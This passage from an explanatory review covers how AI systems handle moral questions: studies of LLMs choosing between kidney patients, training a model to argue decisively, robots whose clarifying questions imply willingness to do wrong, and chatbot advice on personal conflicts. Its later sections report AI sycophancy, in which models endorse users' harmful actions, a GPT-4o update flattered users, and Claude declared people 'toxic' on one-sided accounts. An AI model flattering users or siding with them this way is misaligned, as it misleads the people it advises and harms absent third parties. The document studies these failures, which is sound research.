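Models also tend to commit to an answer when the choice is much harder than most forum disputes. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) presented nine models with pairs of patients who needed the same donor kidney. They told the models each patient's age, number of child dependents and drinking habits before the diagnosis, and that the patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year. They then compared the models' choices with those of people in earlier studies.

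In one pair, both patients are 32. Patient A has one child and had one drink a day, while Patient B has two children and had two drinks a day. GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B chose Patient B in every run at the standard setting, and Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Patient A in every run. Each model was consistent, but their choices conflicted, so consistency doesn't show that a choice was right. Over all 14 pairs, 17% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2–6.2% for the models.

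The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most of the pairs, but models rarely did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but models seldom chose any of these options.

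Choosing a coin flip reflects a different kind of uncertainty from asking for more information. Someone who knows everything relevant about two patients may still find their claims equal and think a coin flip is the fairest way to decide. Asking for more information makes sense only if another fact could break the tie, such as whether the children have another parent. As in the forum study, nobody would have supplied that fact if a model had asked. The experiment shows that models seldom decline to choose when given the option, but it doesn't show that they would fail to ask in a conversation.

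Dickerson and colleagues also trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Before training, these models never chose the coin. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Part of this mismatch was probably unavoidable, because the models' input didn't identify who had made each decision, and two people can react differently to the same pair of patients. The best of the four predicted 65.8% of decisions correctly, about the same as two simple statistical models fitted to the same data (64.4% and 66.6%).

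A model trained to ask more questions can learn how often to hesitate without learning which cases call for it. These models were already right to commit in the easy cases, since they nearly always agreed with people on a separate set of pairs where one patient was better placed in every respect.

### Training a model to commit

The opposite kind of training, which rewards firm argument, also has side effects. For *Consistency Is Not Validity*, published in October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a small model, Gemma 4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of a given ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded it for writing those it judged best. The researchers hoped that a model that argues better would also judge better.

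The researchers tested the model on new material before and after training. They also tested the untrained model with four carefully chosen examples in its prompt.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Indirect replies to people seeking advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party that is | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
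| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

*From Consistency Is Not Validity. The first row covers ambiguous dilemmas. The researchers did not run a matching fable test with the four examples.*

Training made the model more decisive and consistent, but not better at judging. It still sided with the narrator, a form of sycophancy, about as often as before. It accepted the user's framing slightly more often and did slightly worse on the fables, the only one of these tests with agreed right answers. The four examples produced the most direct and consistent replies. They also made the model side with the narrator less often, but with them it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

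The researchers suggest one explanation for why a decisive model might also be easily swayed. A model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs premises, and the easiest ones to use are those in the prompt. Relying on them would also make the model less likely to ask a clarifying question, since asking means treating the user's description as incomplete. Its training gave it no reason to ask. A logic program had checked each dilemma to ensure that no action could satisfy both duties, so the model trained on value conflicts that no missing fact was supposed to resolve.

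The evidence comes from one small model, with a single training run for each version of the method. The model scored its own replies for indirectness and framing. A larger model's scores showed both changes in the same direction, but the two models' scores often differed on individual replies. None of the measures counted clarifying questions, so the link between decisiveness and failing to ask is an inference. The gain in consistency was also narrow. When the order of two arguments written by people was swapped, the model changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs after training, up from 29.9% before.

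## Robots whose questions imply willingness to do wrong

A clarifying question can mislead the person who hears it, so asking more questions isn't always an improvement. Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, give the example of a person who tells a robot to punch "the student" when there are two students, Alice and Bob. The robot asks which one, and when the person says Alice, it replies that it can't punch her because that is forbidden. The robot was never going to punch anyone, but its question suggested that it would punch one of them, and refusing to punch Alice doesn't rule out punching Bob.

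The problem came from the order of steps in robots' software. The software asked a question as soon as it found two possible meanings for a phrase such as "the student", and it did not check whether the action was allowed until the person had answered. This sequence does no harm with a command like "bring me the mug".

The robot asks what a command means, whereas ClarifyDelphi and similar systems ask for facts about a situation. In both cases, the listener can infer something about what the speaker needs to know.

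### What a question implies

Jackson and Williams explain the effect with the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of conversation. Grice held that people normally assume the other person is being cooperative, and he described cooperation with a set of maxims. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant", and the maxim of quantity is to be as informative as required, but no more (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Paul Grice*). In a longer version of their paper with the same title, Jackson and Williams (2022) apply both maxims to questions, under which a cooperative speaker asks only for relevant information, and only as much of it as the conversation requires.

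Someone who hears the robot's question can therefore reason like this:

1. The robot is cooperating, so it needs to know which student I mean.
2. If it were going to refuse either way, it wouldn't need to know.
3. So there is at least one student it would punch.

A robot's question can imply that it is willing to do wrong. Grice called this kind of implication an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without stating it. The listener's inference is sensible, and it is wrong only because the software asked the question before checking whether it needed the answer.

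### The early experiments

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, tested whether people draw this conclusion. They asked 47 people in the United States to imagine a robot with some basic ethical training, standing in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. Participants answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 7. They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the left one or the right one, and answered the same questions again.

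| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Would it be permissible for the robot to destroy a computer? | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Would the robot think it was permissible? | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Would the robot obey an order to do it? | 4.1 | 5.2 |

*Average ratings, where 7 means completely permissible or certain to obey, from Williams and colleagues.*

The first row is the most surprising, because participants changed their own view of the act as well as their view of the robot. On average they still leaned slightly towards calling the act impermissible. But the experiment had no control group, so people may have raised their ratings simply because they answered the same questions twice.

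Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, added a control group. Of 60 new participants, 31 read the exchange about destroying a computer, and 29 read one in which the person said "Inspect the computer" and the robot asked the same question about left and right. Both groups rated how permissible it would be to destroy a computer, before and after reading the exchange. Ratings rose more in the group that read about destruction. The researchers report the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which measures how many times more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't, but not how large the effect is. It was about 9,400 for what the robot would think and 107 for participants' own view.

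*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) reports a third experiment, which used videos of a real robot. The 58 participants first saw a humanoid robot called Pepper in a laboratory where a computer had been running an experiment all night. In a second video, a person told Pepper either to inspect "the computer" or to knock it over, and Pepper asked which computer the person meant. Ratings of how permissible it was to knock over a computer again rose more in the group that saw the harmful command. The difference was about one standard deviation, both for participants' own view and for what they thought the robot believed. This means that the rating of a typical person in the harmful-command group rose more than the ratings of roughly 84% of the other group. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a difference of anywhere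 from about half a standard deviation to one and a half.

Jackson and Williams acknowledge an important weakness in these controlled experiments. The groups differed in what the person said as well as in what the robot asked. Someone who watches a researcher calmly order a robot to knock over a computer may conclude from the order alone that the computer doesn't matter much.

The researchers also don't know what participants inferred from the robot's question. Participants may have decided that damaging important equipment is acceptable, that these computers weren't important after all, or that the robot's maker had a good reason to let it knock things over. Only the first would mean that a moral norm became weaker. In the other two cases, participants would have kept the norm but assumed a fact that made it less relevant. The question would then have worked like a weakener, although it stated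 no new fact.

### Checking every reading before asking

Jackson and Williams's remedy is to check what is allowed before asking anything. They built it into DIARC, a software system for robots that could already ask clarifying questions and recognise forbidden actions. When a command has more than one possible reading, the robot follows these steps:

1. It lists the readings, such as "get the plastic vase" and "get the fragile vase".
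2. For each reading, it makes a temporary copy of what it knows about the world and looks for a series of actions that would carry out the command.
3. It discards a reading if carrying it out would involve a forbidden action or outcome, or if the robot couldn't do it, and records the reason.
4. If no reading remains, it refuses and gives the reason for each one.
5. If one reading remains, it says that it assumes the person meant this and starts work.
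6. If several remain, it asks the person to choose among those and leaves out the rest.

The researchers demonstrated this with a simulated robot whose rules forbade it to destroy anything or to pick up a fragile vase.

| Command | Readings that remain | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the notebook" | Red notebook, green notebook | Asks which one |
| "Get the vase" | Plastic vase | Says it assumes the plastic one, explains why it can't get the fragile one, and fetches the plastic one |
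| "Destroy the notebook" | None | Says it can't destroy either notebook because destroying is forbidden |

*Examples from Jackson and Williams.*

When only one permissible reading of a command remains, the robot could ask for confirmation before acting. Jackson and Williams decided against this because it would slow down people with good intentions, who probably meant that reading anyway. The robot may still fetch the wrong vase, for instance if the person meant a third one that it can't see, but fetching that vase is at least allowed. Jackson and Williams recommend confirmation where a wrong guess could have serious consequences, and they note that the person is less likely to have meant the permissible reading when a command has dozens of forbidden readings and only one permissible one. A command as vague as "Take the thing to the place" has too many readings to simulate.

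The method removes misleading questions but doesn't add useful ones. Each simulation either allows a reading or rules it out, with no step for asking about a fact that would decide which. If a person says "Shred the letter", a robot with a rule against destroying things would refuse, even if the person owned the letter and had a right to shred it. Asking whose letter it was would be a clarifying question in the full sense, because the answer could change the verdict.

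### The test with the cash boxes

To test the remedy, Jackson and Williams showed 80 people in the United States one of two videos. In both, a man arrives at an office, learns from the robot Pepper that nobody else is in, decides he deserves a bonus and tells Pepper to steal the cash box. In one video, Pepper asks whether he means the green cash box or the red one. In the other, it follows the new method and says it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. The researchers used staged videos partly because they couldn't ethically make participants ask a robot to do something they believed was immoral.

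| Prediction about the refusal, compared with the question | Bayes factor |
|---|---|
| People think the robot sees the theft as less permissible | 12,924 |
| People find the robot's reply more appropriate | 7,691 |
| People find the robot more intelligent | 798 |
| People themselves see the theft as less permissible | 18.7 |

*Strength of the evidence for each prediction, from Jackson and Williams.*

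In this test, both groups heard the same command and only the robot's reply differed. That avoids the main weakness of the earlier experiments and makes this the best evidence that the reply itself affects what people think. The evidence is much stronger for people's view of the robot than for their own view of stealing, though the Bayes factor for the latter, 18.7, is still strong by the usual conventions.

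The comparison doesn't show whether the question made stealing seem more acceptable or the refusal reminded people that it is wrong. Jackson and Williams recognise this and conclude that their method either reinforced the norm or avoided weakening it. A third group who saw the man give the command but heard no reply could have separated these two explanations.

The video with the question also ended before the man's answer and the robot's refusal. The researchers expect that a later refusal might shrink the difference but not remove it, since a robot that refuses to steal one box might still be willing to steal the other. They didn't test this.

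### Later work on refusals

All four experiments come from the same laboratory at the Colorado School of Mines, and none had more than 80 participants in its analysis. The 2019 study is partly a replication, since it found effects of similar size with videos instead of written descriptions. Jackson's doctoral thesis, *Agency and Influence* (2022), moves from the work on clarifying questions to studies of how robots should refuse immoral commands.

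Refusals can mislead in much the same way as questions. If someone tells a robot to steal a heavy backpack and it replies only that its arms are too weak, it may seem willing to steal a lighter one. For *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (2025), Hanson, Briggs and colleagues showed 97 people videos in which someone told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping woman. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Participants chose the best of four refusals. In 258 of 291 choices, they picked one that gave the moral reason, and in 13 they picked one that mentioned only the robot's inability. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show how each refusal would affect people's own moral views.

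People also prefer direct refusals. In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, by Mott, Smith and colleagues, 200 people rated a robot's replies to requests to do things like help someone cheat or tamper with a colleague's pay. They judged direct replies more appropriate and more likely to be effective than indirect ones. Jackson and Williams had earlier suggested trying questions that draw attention to the violated norm, such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?" Such a question avoids implying willingness, but the results on directness suggest that a plain refusal may work better.

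It isn't clear whether chatbots' questions have the same effect. In 2019, Jackson and Williams said the answer was unknown for systems without a robot body, such as Apple's assistant Siri. The two experiments that used only written descriptions suggest that people don't have to see a robot, but participants still imagined one that could destroy a computer. Related work has concentrated on refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies language models' refusals by features such as whether they appeal to ethics, and *When Robots Say No* (2025) compares a robot that obeys unsafe commands with robots that refuse in two ways. A comparable test for chatbots would include a clarifying question among the replies.

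### When a question is misplaced

A question is misplaced when no answer could change the verdict. The robot experiments suggest that asking such a question can also do harm by making the verdict seem open. A system that counts only the user's time as a reason not to ask would overlook this harm.

The rule allows questions about serious wrongdoing when the answer could change what the robot should do. "Alice or Bob?" is misplaced because the robot would refuse either way, but "Is this for the fight scene in the play?" could reveal that the person wants a staged punch. *Why and How Robots Should Say No* discusses an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot receives an urgent order as if it were routine, and points out that a clarifying dialogue could have revealed the urgency. The rule would allow that dialogue, because learning of the urgency would have changed what the robot should do.

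ClarifyDelphi generates a question for every situation, so it breaks the rule by design. If someone describes trying to poison their child and the system responds with "Why did you want to?", the question may suggest that some reason would have made this acceptable.

### From commands to judgments

Someone who says "I hit my brother. Was that wrong?" is asking about something that has already happened, so a system that replies "Why did you hit him?" can't seem willing to do the hitting. By Grice's reasoning, though, it may still seem to accept that there could be a good reason. That impression would be accurate, because the brother may have been attacking someone. A system that avoided the question would condemn people who acted in self-defence.

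The implicature is also weaker when someone asks for a judgment than when they give a command. The reason for an act can affect how much blame someone deserves even if it can't excuse the act, so "why?" can be relevant even after the verdict of "wrong" is settled. People also ask why in order to help or to reproach, while "Alice or Bob?" has fewer such uses. The robot experiments give a reason to expect some effect on people who ask for judgments, but they don't show how large it would be, because their participants judged what a robot might do, not what they themselves had done.

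One part of Jackson and Williams's remedy would work badly in a system that judges conduct. When a single permissible reading remains, the robot assumes that the person meant it. This is fairly safe for a robot, because a wrong guess still leads to a permissible action. A system that judged conduct this way would assume that everyone who read a partner's messages had permission, and would excuse those who had none.

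A system that gives moral verdicts can still check the possible answers before asking a question. It could work out its verdict under each plausible answer and, if the verdict is always the same, give it immediately. If the verdict depends on the answer, the system can state its default judgment along with the question: "Hitting him was wrong unless you were protecting yourself or someone else. Were you?" This makes clear that most reasons wouldn't excuse the act. Like a conditional verdict, though, it shows a dishonest asker which answer to give.

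## Chatbots advising users about their own conflicts

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel with their partner, the chatbot has only their account of it. A clarifying question gives that person another chance to tell their side, which may or may not make the account fairer. AI companies publish rules on when their models should ask clarifying questions, and researchers have measured what happens when a model sides with the user.

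### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on October 29, 2026. This version is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, a new section tells the model to state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly, and not to decide silently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and adds that a model facing an ambiguous question should cover every reading if it can. For the partner's messages, that allows three replies:

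- "Assuming she hadn't agreed, you were wrong to read them."
- "Fine if she had agreed, wrong if she had not."
- "Had she agreed?"

Unlike a hedge, all three identify the missing fact. The first gives a single verdict immediately but relies on the user to object if the assumption is false.

It is less clear when the model should prefer one of these to another. In one of the Spec's examples, an agent that automatically pays bills asks before paying one if the bank details have changed. Almost anyone would agree with that, since the money might go to a thief. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers like this, too obvious to help much with difficult cases. Unlike a mistaken payment, a wrong verdict on a quarrel does no immediate harm, but it may do harm later if the user acts on it.

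Earlier versions mostly treated clarifying questions as a way to understand instructions. OpenAI (2025) recommended them where an action depends on assumptions about the user's goals, and gave the example of a model that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop". When someone asks "Was that wrong?", the goal is clear, but a fact about what happened is missing, often one about another person.

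The rules also differ in how easily a user can set them aside. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of the February 2025 version, in which "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" was a guideline and "Don't be sycophantic" was a user-level rule. Guidelines are weak defaults that context can override, while a user-level rule applies unless the user explicitly overrides it. "Just tell me, yes or no" would therefore be enough to stop the questions but not to permit flattery, so the model would have to give a straight verdict even if it was unwelcome.

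Two of OpenAI's current values support different responses to moral questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes human agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. Agency favours leaving the judgment to the user, while care favours considering the partner, who isn't part of the conversation. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI says that a model can help someone reflect, for instance on whether they would regret sending an angry email, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. Asking "How do you think she would describe it?" fits both values, because it prompts the user to consider the partner's side without deciding for the user.

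Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the difference. If that description is right, Claude relies more on its own judgment and less on a stated default when deciding whether to ask a question. Claude models asked clarifying questions more often than other models in *Knowing but Not Showing*'s test of general questions, but that test can't show whether the constitution was the reason.

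Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter and agree with users too much (sycophancy), although the Spec discouraged this. OpenAI attributed this partly to an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

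### The effect of a model that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied a form of flattery they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it rejects their stated belief but tells them what they hoped to hear.

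The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done. In response to general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so 47 percentage points more often on average. The models also said the poster was not at fault in 51% of 2,000 "Am I the Asshole" posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and they endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as deceiving someone.

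These rates count only replies that explicitly endorsed the action or explicitly declined to endorse it. For the median model, that was 885 of 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of 6,560 harmful actions, or less than a third of each set. A reply that only asked for a missing fact would presumably have been left out, so the rates don't show how often the models asked questions.

Two experiments then tested how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants read a post from the forum about a conflict for which readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum's readers, and answered questions as if they were the poster. In the other, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with an AI model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.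 The sycophantic version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

| Measure | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right people thought they were | +2.04 (62%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (−28%) | −0.49 (−10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

*Difference between the sycophantic and the other model, on scales from 1 to 7, from Cheng and colleagues.*

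Repairing the relationship meant apologising, putting things right or changing one's own behaviour. The sycophantic model had a much smaller effect on people's willingness to do this when they discussed their own conflicts. The percentages imply an average of about 4.9 with the non-sycophantic model and 4.4 with the sycophantic one, so both groups still leaned towards making amends. The researchers had chosen fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, and people may already have made up their minds about events they had lived through. In both experiments, participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

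*Science* published a later version of the study in March 2026. In *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article about it, Lee (2026) reports that the study had 2,405 participants in total and that, in one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%.

All these differences are between two AI models, so part of the gap could come from the non-sycophantic model making people doubt themselves, not only from the sycophantic one making them surer. The second experiment also had no independent account of who had been at fault. Some participants may have been in the right, and for them a weaker wish to apologise would be reasonable. The first experiment avoids that problem because the forum had blamed every poster, but its participants only imagined themselves in the poster's place.

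The most useful result for clarifying questions is exploratory. The sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person in the conflict, and less likely to bring up that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this narrower focus may be why people became less willing to make amends, citing earlier research in which people who focused on themselves were less inclined to repair relationships. But the two models also differed in their verdicts, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from leaving the other person out.

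### People who hand the judgment over

In the experiments, researchers assigned people to a model and told them what to discuss. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do unprompted, using software that analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude without showing the researchers any individual user's text. Among other things, the study looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which is present when a user delegates moral judgments to the AI. The term describes a risk, not a demonstrated harm, because a transcript rarely reveals the user's own values.

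The most common severe problem was the potential to give users false beliefs about reality. It occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, so severe delegation of moral judgment was rarer still. Many of the conversations were about coding or office work, though, and rates were substantially higher in those about relationships and lifestyle. Anthropic's report on how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which the blogger Simon Willison quotes, found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships. That figure is far higher mainly because it counts a milder problem within a narrower group of conversations.

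In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, Claude acted as a moral arbiter. It declared people "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" based only on the user's account, and told users what to do about the relationship without first asking them to clarify their own values.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the study's three kinds of distortion had more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also gave sycophantic replies higher ratings. A company that trains a model on such ratings may therefore reward it for judging too readily. Some users might rate these conversations differently later. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent messages written by Claude and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

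The question that Sharma and colleagues found missing, "What matters to you in a relationship?", asks about values, whereas a clarifying question as defined at the start asks about a fact, such as "Did she know you were reading her messages?" The researchers hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI that substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering the user, even with good intentions. This is a sound reason to ask about values when someone is deciding whether to stay with a partner. It is a weaker reason when they ask whether they wronged that partner, because the partner's claim to privacy doesn't depend on the values of the person who read the messages.

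### Warmth and deference

When a model asks a user about the other person in a conflict, the question can be kind or can sound like an accusation. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* shows that kindness is easy to confuse with sycophancy. It defines receptiveness as using language that shows a willingness to engage with someone's view, even while disagreeing, and deference as changing one's judgment to suit that person. If a user likes a poem that the model thinks is bad, the model can be receptive without deferring by saying, "I can understand why you like it, but I think it has important flaws." Saying "I like the poem" would be deferential but not receptive.

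Common tests for social sycophancy tend to confuse it with receptiveness. The researchers used three measures from ELEPHANT, a set of tests for social sycophancy, and one from earlier work. The measures look for signs such as validation, indirectness and positive language, and replies that scored higher on them also tended to be more receptive (a correlation of 0.64). When a language model reworded people's comments on "Am I the Asshole" to be more receptive, it kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, but the sycophancy scores rose sharply.

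The researchers then showed 200 people pairs of replies that both told a poster they were in the wrong. Participants rated the receptive version of a human comment 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to it. For replies by language models, which were already more receptive than most people's comments, receptive wording raised the quality rating by only 0.13 points. Participants who themselves blamed the poster also preferred receptive wording. But all the participants were judging advice to a stranger, and someone who has just learned that they are at fault may react differently.

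To measure deference separately, the researchers gave each model the same conflict twice, once as told by the person involved and once in neutral third person. A case scores 1 if the model blamed that person more in the third-person version, 0 if it blamed them less and 0.5 if it blamed them equally. An average above 0.5 means the model tends to blame people less when they tell their own story.

| Model | No change | Told to be receptive | Reply reworded afterwards |
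|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

*Average deference score, from Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy.*

Telling the models to be receptive made them more lenient towards the user. Claude Sonnet 5's score of 0.56 means that the share of cases in which it was easier on the narrator was 12 percentage points higher than the share in which it was harder on them. The increase in leniency almost disappeared when the model first wrote its reply and then reworded it without changing the judgment. A system that asks clarifying questions could likewise decide what it would say to each possible answer before wording the question warmly.

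The scores near 0.5 are less reassuring than they look, partly because opposite changes cancel out. A model that blamed the narrator more in 20 of 100 third-person versions, less in another 20 and equally in the remaining 60 would score exactly 0.5 despite changing its judgment in 40 cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling posts from another viewpoint flipped about a quarter of verdicts, and a model could flip that many and still score near 0.5.

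Rewriting a user's post in the third person keeps the same facts, chosen by the same narrator. If the post leaves out what the narrator's girlfriend said before an argument, that is still missing when "I" becomes "he". Comparing a model's verdicts on the two versions therefore shows whether the model favours the person asking, but not whether it allows for a one-sided account, so a model could give the same verdict on both and still be wrong about the conflict.

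Models cleared 51% of posters whom the forum had blamed, but some of this apparent sycophancy may have been reasonable disagreement with the forum. In the experiment, even when the top comment and a model agreed that a poster was in the wrong, participants disagreed with them 27% of the time. The models have also changed since then. OpenAI said in an October 29 notice, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), that it was making GPT-6's chat replies less flattering for users of its free and cheapest plans.

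### Asking about the other person's view

A clarifying question might correct a one-sided account by getting the user to supply what the other person would have said. A user who is asked "What had she told you about her phone?" may remember that she had asked for privacy, and the verdict can take that into account. The user may also see the answer without needing a verdict. The evidence for this benefit is indirect, because Cheng and colleagues varied whether the model endorsed the user, not whether it asked questions. Repeating their live experiment with a model that asked about the other person but gave no verdict would show whether attention to that person is enough to make people more willing to apologise.

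The same question can also lead users to justify themselves. Asked "How would she describe it?", a user might reply "She'd say she has nothing to hide", which sounds like permission but is only the user's guess. Models often relied on clients' unverified claims in *DLawBench*'s simulated legal interviews. A chatbot that did the same after asking about the partner would be worse than one that hadn't asked, because its verdict would seem to have considered her view.

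Some questions are easier to answer in a self-serving way than others. Nobody else can check the user's answer to "Why did you read her messages?", and the user has probably prepared one already. The partner also knows the answer to "Had she given you the passcode?", so a false answer would be a lie rather than a generous reading of the user's own motives. The path model of blame leads straight to the question about motive, which makes sense for a curious listener but is risky when the person answering is also the one being judged. A system can still ask about motive, but it should treat the reply as a claim, for example by saying, "If you were worried about her safety, that makes it less serious."

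Further questions also delay help. Dutta and colleagues measured this delay only on factual questions with simulated users. A few more turns matter little in most quarrels, but if a user describes being hit, asking how the partner saw it delays advice on safety and suggests that some answer might excuse the violence. The model would do better to ask whether the user is safe now.

Whether questions annoy people who want an answer probably depends on how many there are and what they imply. People in Zheng and colleagues' experiment felt better understood after answering two questions, but those questions were about everyday choices such as buying earbuds. Questions about a partner's feelings may be less welcome because they can imply that the user has behaved badly. Users gave Cheng and colleagues' non-sycophantic model lower ratings, but this doesn't settle the matter because they were reacting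 to disagreement, not questions.

User ratings would be a poor way to decide how often a chatbot should ask clarifying questions. Users may give a low rating at the time to a question that leads them to see that they owe an apology, and the partner who receives the apology cannot rate the conversation. Cheng and colleagues asked about willingness to repair the relationship straight after the conversation. In a trial, researchers could contact both people a few weeks later to find out whether the user had apologised and whether the other person thought the chatbot had understood what happened.
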